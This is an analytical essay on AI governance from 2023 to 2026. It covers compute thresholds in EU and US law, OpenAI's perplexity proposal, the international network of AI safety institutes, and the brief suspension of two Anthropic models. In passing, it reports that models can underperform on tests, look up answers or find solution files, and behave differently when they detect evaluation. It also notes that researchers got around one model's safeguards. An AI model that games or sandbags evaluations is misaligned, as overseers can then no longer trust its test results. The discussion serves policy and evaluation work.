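Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. The paper carried a notice that its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. A year later, in a July 2024 paper quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, Hooker found "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk and argued that thresholds "as currently implemented" were shortsighted and likely to fail.

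Hooker's main argument was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on this critique in a list of ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold:

- A developer can let a finished model spend more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning step by step or by producing many answers and picking the best. None of this adds to its training compute.
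- Through distillation, a smaller model can learn from the outputs of a larger one and reach similar ability with much less training.
- Fine-tuning can add abilities for typically less than 1% of the original compute.

Heim and Koessler replied in a paper that Hooker had described the existing rules inaccurately and had overlooked the thresholds' purpose as a filter. A filter has to be inexpensive to use and available early, even if it makes mistakes. Capability tests track risk better, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and a company could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them.

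Heim and Koessler had a weaker answer to the problem of improvements made after training. They cited estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which is within that range, so an enhanced model at the European threshold could perform like an unenhanced one at the American threshold. They suggested setting thresholds with a margin of about a factor of ten. They also expected progress to be gradual, and thought the largest models would stay ahead because they benefit from the same improvements.

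Compute thresholds looked less secure once developers began to rely heavily on computation at the time of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". It also acknowledged that each technique for using more computation stops helping at some point, and that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of the computation if a user gave it 100,000 times the usual amount. Regulators could also count computation at the time of use, but then the same model would be regulated for one customer and exempt for another.

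A fixed threshold also covers more models as spending grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. If so, a European regulator staffed for a dozen models would have to raise the threshold or check each model less carefully.

SB 1047 drew politicians and activists into the debate. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, defended the compute threshold as a clear way to exempt models already known to be incapable of causing critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, accepted some of the criticism but said that an imperfect measure was no reason to do nothing. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order would only have required the developer of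 such a model to report to the government.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, sided with the critics of model size as a measure of risk. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he also rejected waiting for a catastrophe, and asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. Such rules face the difficulty Heim and Koessler described, because somebody has to decide which models to test before there is any evidence.

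Hooker's criticism is most convincing when crossing a threshold has serious legal consequences. If a reporting threshold wrongly captures a model, its developer has to file some unnecessary paperwork. Under SB 1047, the same mistake could have exposed the developer to duties and lawsuits, and the bill had no capability test to correct it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends thresholds only as an easy but imperfect way to pick out models for further attention.

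### Separate decisions, similar numbers

No treaty or international body set these thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues had hoped that the United States or Britain would regulate first and that allies would later build an international regime together. Governments regulated separately and counted different things. The American order covered both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with integer operations could in theory reduce its European total. Chinese scholars also included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" in a 2024 draft AI law.

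*Frontier AI Regulation* could plausibly have influenced the American figure, since the order came less than four months after the paper and used the same number for the same kind of model. But the order cites no source, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that various scholars and AI companies supported thresholds. The 10²⁶ figure in SB 1047 could have come directly from the order. The European figure is harder to trace, because it differs from the example in *Frontier AI Regulation* and the Act doesn't explain it.

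| What scholars proposed | What governments wrote by the end of 2024 | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a first filter | Thresholds in the American order and the AI Act | Kept | Plausible |
| Developers report large training runs | Reports to the US government; notice to the European Commission | Kept | Plausible |
| Developers test models and assess their risks | Required in the EU; in the United States, only a duty to report results | Kept in the EU, narrowed in the United States | Resemblance only |
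| A licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one | No such licence | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| A threshold that falls by formula | Officials may change the number | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| Minimal requirements for releasing open models from just below the threshold | No such rule | Dropped | Nothing to grade |

Governments left out licences, which was consistent with the paper's advice. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing suitable only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. It could also concentrate power in the few companies that obtained a licence.

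Automatic revision would have made a practical difference sooner. If a formula had halved the American threshold every year from October 2023, it would have fallen to 5 × 10²⁵ after one year. It would have covered new models as large as the 405-billion-parameter one by about March 2025, though President Trump had revoked the order by then.

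## Compute thresholds revised, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. The Commerce Department had published a draft reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10²⁶ threshold and would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule by then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the AI Diffusion Rule used the same threshold to identify "controlled models". Officials withdrew that rule in May 2025, after which the threshold remained only in state bills.

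*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order nevertheless proved that governments can run a compute reporting system and that cloud companies can supply the data. This is a generous reading of about a year's experience, because nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete.

### Europe adds a second figure

The EU kept its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk and added a much lower one for identifying general-purpose models. The AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as giving information to firms that build on it, but does not state how large such a model must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July, two weeks before those duties began. They set an indicative figure of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text, speech,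 images or video. That much computation costs about $100,000 at the prices Clark used in 2024. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category, whatever its size.

The Commission's April draft had suggested 10²² FLOP. The law firm Orrick compared the draft with the final guidelines in *EU Commission* (2025), found changes on several other points, and expected more as the technology developed. The final guidelines give some grounds for their threshold. They list eight small models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, that took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Act gives no such evidence for its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

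A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original did. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, explained that firms making small changes should not carry the full burden.

A medical software firm that used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would not become a provider. It would have used twice the figure for a general-purpose model, but only about 0.5% of the computation used in the original training. To become a provider, it would have to use more than 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $13 million at Clark's prices. With that much computation, it could train a new model from scratch that would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

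If the firm cannot find out how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm would then face a test almost four times as strict. Very few modifications will reach either figure, since fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the original computation. The rule spares small businesses but is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation.

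### Simplification and enforcement

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, dates the amending regulation to 8 July. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 12 or 16 months depending on the type of system. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, it rolled back nothing already in force, which would include the 10²⁵ presumption, applied since August 2025. There is no record that the Commission has used its separate power to change the figure.

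The Omnibus gave more work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. OpenAI's chatbot is therefore supervised by the AI Office, while a national authority would normally supervise a tool that another company builds on the same OpenAI model.

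On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By October the Commission faced criticism for enforcing the Act too slowly and assigning too few resources to it (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

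Enforcement is also difficult because there are no agreed technical standards to test against. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reported that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign. Following the code helps a company show compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following an official standard would.

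The Commission also relies on developers to report how much computation they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had built an independent way to check such figures. Cloud companies' billing records could partly check them now, though not for developers that own their data centres. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would be harder to evade, but they need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to become common enough to rely on.

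### States combine compute with revenue

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report favoured combining compute with other measures. Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September, and his office presented it as building on their recommendations. The link between expert advice and law is therefore documented, which it never was for the 2023 executive order.

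SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and uses two tests. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The following invented companies show how the tests combine:

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
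|---|---|---|---|
| Retail chain | 10²⁴ operations | $50 billion | None |
| AI start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | $50 million | Publish basic information about new frontier models; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| Established AI developer | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | $10 billion | The start-up's duties, plus a published safety framework and reports on risks from models used inside the company |

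California's law normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that relied on the cost of training, but the final law uses California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also combines compute with revenue. Unlike the other two laws, it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

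In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating AI companies rather than individual models, and suggested using spending on AI research and development to decide which companies the rules cover. Many safety measures, such as protection against theft, a channel for staff complaints and rules for using AI inside the company, depend on how the company works rather than on any single model. Developers also constantly update models and derive smaller ones from them, so under a law that attaches to each model, regulators must keep deciding which version counts as new.

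California chose a revenue test, which is easier to audit but misses companies that have funding but no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence. A spending test would cover such a company, but under SB 53 it could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework.

### Why compute became a weaker guide

The January 2025 release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, illustrated several of the critics' objections at once. R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million.

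DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. R1 learned to reason at length before answering, which used more computation for each answer, and its scores in mathematics and programming came close to those of o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train several much smaller models, a method called distillation, which passed on some of its gains. Neither the cheaper training nor these later improvements required crossing a compute threshold.

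The EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards a model's total, so a developer can't avoid a threshold by moving computation into that stage. But an operation used there may add more ability than one used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, on Anthropic's internal index of general ability, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5, although the two had almost identical pretraining results. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than either but scored only 137.

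The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category regardless of its training compute. SB 53 gives California officials no comparable power, so a wealthy company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the law, no matter how capable those models were.

### How many models exceed each figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

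By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used well over 10²⁶. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so Epoch AI also looked for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest ones known to exceed 10²⁵. The threshold was meant to be applied before testing, but outside researchers use test scores to work out which models may have crossed it.

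*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The paper also considers a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a small office to examine properly. But it would also release older models from scrutiny as the frontier advanced, even if they were still dangerous.

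### The risk thresholds promised at Seoul

If compute is only a first filter, someone still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify shared thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. They intended to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

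The Paris summit's declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. Companies that had made separate commitments at Seoul still published their own thresholds. SB 53 later required large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic abilities. But each company chooses its own, so two developers can test for the same danger and reach different conclusions about when to stop. Governments returned to common capability thresholds only in 2026, in a statement by 21 countries.

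### Perplexity as a replacement

The next proposal for a common measure came from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity. He attributes most of a model's intelligence to learning to predict text, so the quality of its predictions should show how far the technology has advanced.

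Perplexity is calculated from the loss, the measure of a model's errors:

Perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

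Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI supported the idea a week later. They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a figure for this limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

Heim and Koessler had described compute as the first step in a chain that leads to loss, then ability, then risk. Perplexity measures loss directly, so it would reflect algorithmic improvements that compute figures miss. According to TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, preferred it to using compute alone for this reason. But perplexity is harder for outsiders to check, because measuring it requires running the model on a chosen text.

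Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's average loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 800, the average is 2.5 and the perplexity is about 12.2. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would still need to agree on a test text that no developer had used in training.

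On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index, at 149.
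- **It is easy to game.** A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- **It would push developers towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan considers that stage more likely to produce models that act against human intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

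OpenAI's own data support the first objection. TheZvi notes that they show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though pretraining has improved rapidly since. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the most advanced closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. That would be a large effect for one measure, but developers under a limit would have more reason to invest in everything it doesn't cover.

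The more serious objection to using perplexity in law is that companies could game it. A company could make its perplexity look worse without making any false statement, whereas to stay below a compute threshold it has to use less computation or lie about it, and a lie might show up in its cloud bills. Kaplan proposed tracking three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but most of them require a trained model to test.

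### Whether the filter stayed revisable

Governments kept the scholars' first filter more faithfully than they kept the process for revising it.

| What scholars proposed | Position in December 2026 | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute picks out models for closer attention | A presumption in the EU; combined with revenue in three American states | Kept | Plausible for the papers; documented for California's expert report |
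| Developers report large training runs to the government | Required in the EU; no general federal duty in the United States since January 2025 | Kept in the EU, dropped in the United States | Plausible |
| Capability thresholds determine the safeguards | Companies set their own, and large ones must publish them in California | Narrowed | Plausible |
| Officials revise the number regularly | Allowed in the EU, with no change on record; recommendations to the legislature in California | Narrowed | Plausible |

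The EU's version is closest to the original purpose because its threshold creates only a presumption. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm, though officials have to spend time on exceptions. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. Raising it would reduce the caseload but leave more models like R1 to the Commission's discretion.

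In California, changing the 10²⁶ compute threshold requires a new law. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 only has the state's Department of Technology recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the threshold. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

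## AI safety institutes and their international network, 2023 to 2026

AI developers mostly set their own capability thresholds and test their own models against them, so outsiders have to trust the results unless someone else can repeat the tests. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark urged governments to learn to measure AI themselves. From 2023, governments in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia opened institutes to do so. Most of these institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

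### The first institutes

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley summit that November, it became the AI Safety Institute. A paper that ministers presented to Parliament said the institute would test advanced AI systems, research their safety and exchange information with others, but was not a regulator. The institute belongs to a ministry and has no statute of its own, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding.

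Matt Clifford, whom Whittlestone and Clark had thanked for comments, sat on the taskforce's advisory board, so it is plausible that their paper had some influence. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, was also on the board, but that paper had recommended a shared international laboratory, the AI Safety Project, rather than national testing offices.

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute the week of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tested face recognition systems in 2019. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. Other governments followed, usually by giving the work to an existing organisation.

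| Body | Start | Host | Legal basis or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | A government agency for information technology | Government decision, with no law of its own |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | A university research centre | The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | AI Act |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | The industry ministry | C$50 million over five years |
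| Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| France's INESIA | January 2025 | Existing state bodies, working together | No new legal entity |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | The industry department | A$29.9 million |

The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can demand access to a model and have its developer fined for refusing. It has had that power since August 2026. Korea's law provides for an institute but leaves enforcement to the science ministry.

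The others rely on agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reports. Later that year, British and American staff jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Neither institute could have delayed either release if the results had been bad.

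### A network without a secretariat

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. They wanted their institutes' technical work to be compatible, but the statement set no budget, deadlines or duties. The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join the network as separate members.

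The four areas of work in the San Francisco mission statement were research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and voices.

Researchers who wrote about the Network around its launch wanted more than this, mainly common standards, mutual recognition of tests, a secretariat and a role for China.

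| What researchers asked for | What the Network has provided | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | A voluntary best-practice document in July 2026 | Narrowed | Plausible |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Joint exercises that compare methods | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| A permanent secretariat | One member coordinates, Britain in 2026 | Narrowed | Resemblance only |
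| A role for China | No membership | Dropped | Nothing to grade |

Under mutual recognition, a developer whose model had passed a test in Singapore would not have to repeat it in Canada. This saves the developer money only if both countries require the test. In 2024 hardly any of the Network's members required such tests, so there were few requirements for it to harmonise.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but stayed outside the Network. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Network members can still test open-weight Chinese models, but they have no joint channel for warning Chinese developers about a dangerous result or learning how those developers test unreleased models.

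### Three joint exercises

In the first exercise, in November 2024, specialists from Britain, the United States and Singapore tested the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They examined its general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when it should have answered only from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments could give the same model the same test and disagree about how capable it was.

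Singapore led the second exercise, which began in February 2025 and covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. These tested whether the models protected privacy, refused to help with violent crime and with non-violent crime, respected intellectual property, and resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people also reviewed them.

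The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied by language, so an institute that relied on such a grader alone could mistake a grading error in Telugu, for example, for a difference in the model's behavior. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan actions and use tools to carry them out. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the problem areas, and names Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the exercise. The testers used both open and closed models and took their tasks from public tests. They concentrated on problems of method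 rather than ranking the models. An agent's score depends on its tools and surrounding software as well as on the model, so testers can differ on more settings than when they test a model alone.

The participants named for the second and third exercises include every member of the Network except the United States. The exercises required very little trust between governments because they used public tests and mostly models that anyone could obtain. They don't show whether ten governments could share an unreleased model as the British and American institutes did in 2024.

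### New names

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute (still AISI). The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told it to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

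The Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would be Network Coordinator. The institutes in Canada, Singapore and Australia kept "safety" in their names.

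The United States kept its institute's testing work under the new name but partly redirected it toward competition with China. President Biden had made the institute the main point of contact for voluntary testing in October 2024, and Lutnick gave CAISI a similar role. CAISI continued to test models before release, and it also began publishing assessments of Chinese models, starting with DeepSeek's in autumn 2025. In a February 2026 account of the Network's work, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

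The Network's own work changed less. Its first exercise was already about how to measure, so the new name fits most of what members had been doing together. But the name omits the reason for measuring, and the Network's later publications put more emphasis on helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence.

### The first best-practice document

In San Diego, members had compared their methods for automated testing. UK AISI described growing agreement on core principles but listed unsettled questions, such as how to test a complete AI system with its tools and safeguards. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, with companies and civil society groups, during a large machine-learning conference. The Network had its first best-practice document ready for the meeting.

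*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is an 18-page guide for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that a computer grades, often with another language model, and assumes that the evaluator uses existing tests.

The guide recommends that an evaluator first define what the test will measure and why, then check that a public benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, measures it. A benchmark can't distinguish between leading models if they all score near the top, and its answers may have been in a model's training data. The guide also recommends running each question several times, comparing a sample of the automated grades with human judgments, and keeping full records of what the model received and wrote.

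Much of the advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. A model that misunderstands the instructions will look weaker than it is, but it may look stronger than it is if the evaluator keeps adjusting until the score on particular questions improves. The guide therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the method, and 20–30% held back until the final test.

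For a benchmark of 500 questions, this could mean 5, 370 and 125. If the model answers 60% of the last 125 correctly, the usual formula gives this margin of error at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.086

The true figure is probably within about 9 percentage points of 60%. If the evaluator had used all 500 questions for the final score, the margin would have been about 4 points, but the score might have been too high. Two models at 60% and 65% could easily swap ranks on another set of 125 questions. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that an evaluator with many questions can use a smaller share for adjustment.

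It also warns that models can spoil a test. Some look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. Others behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and a model may detect these signs without mentioning them. Evaluators should read transcripts, report any suspicion of testing that the model expresses, and consider how far it weakens the result.

The guide doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, or the interpretation of results. These topics bear most directly on questions such as whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The members may address them later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round will pay particular attention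 to agents.

Individual institutes have begun to fill some of the gaps with their own posts. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems, and France's wrote about priorities when time and money are short. Canada's argued for disclosing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), treats good reporting as a precondition for "meaningful oversight", a goal that the joint guide mostly leaves aside.

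The documented academic influence on the guide comes from the research it cites on how to test agents and analyse test records, rather than from the institutional proposals of 2023. The guide also draws heavily on the American guidance document NIST AI 800-2. NIST noted in February that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The United States had a large part in the first written result, although it was absent from two of the three exercises.

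### Whether the Network is only a forum

Critics can fairly call the Network a forum. It has no treaty or inspectors, it cannot obtain a model from a developer, and a member that ignores its advice suffers no penalty. Its first guide took 20 months and covers only one kind of testing.

The Network's defenders reply that governments need comparable measurements before they can agree on anything else. In the British announcement of the new name, an official argued that companies deploy AI globally and that "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". UK AISI expects an agreed method to make results easier to compare.

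The first joint exercise supports this reply. If small choices in method could lead three institutes to different scores for the same model, mutual recognition would be reckless, and a shared capability threshold would mean something different in each country. But the members have not yet shown that the guide solves this problem. They could test it by having several institutes follow it separately on the same model and publish how far their scores differ. Even if the scores were close, governments would still have to decide what to do about a dangerous model, and the Network has no procedure for that.

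### American review before release

In 2026 the United States came closer to making such decisions itself. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with weakened or no safeguards, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. The stated benefits include "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide whether to act on a bad result.

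The previous day, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press compared a draft order from May with the final text and found that both expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or clearance. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, but President Trump shelved it. Some participants wanted compulsory testing, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, secured a voluntary scheme and a 30-day limit.

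Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs officials to develop a classified test of a model's ability in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The threshold is therefore based on capability rather than compute, but the public cannot see where it lies.

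Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. News reports often described this as 30 days before public release, though public release could come later than the release to partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can fix their software before attackers get the model.

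The order never mentions CAISI. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought assessments under the order might build on CAISI's earlier evaluations. But the order gives an intelligence agency the power to designate a model and covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI also looks at biological and chemical risks.

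### The suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

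The concern came from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed the directive, which the firm considered the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

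The department lifted the restrictions at the end of June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only to US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The company reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in repeating this praise, but if its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the old safeguards, which had led to the restrictions.

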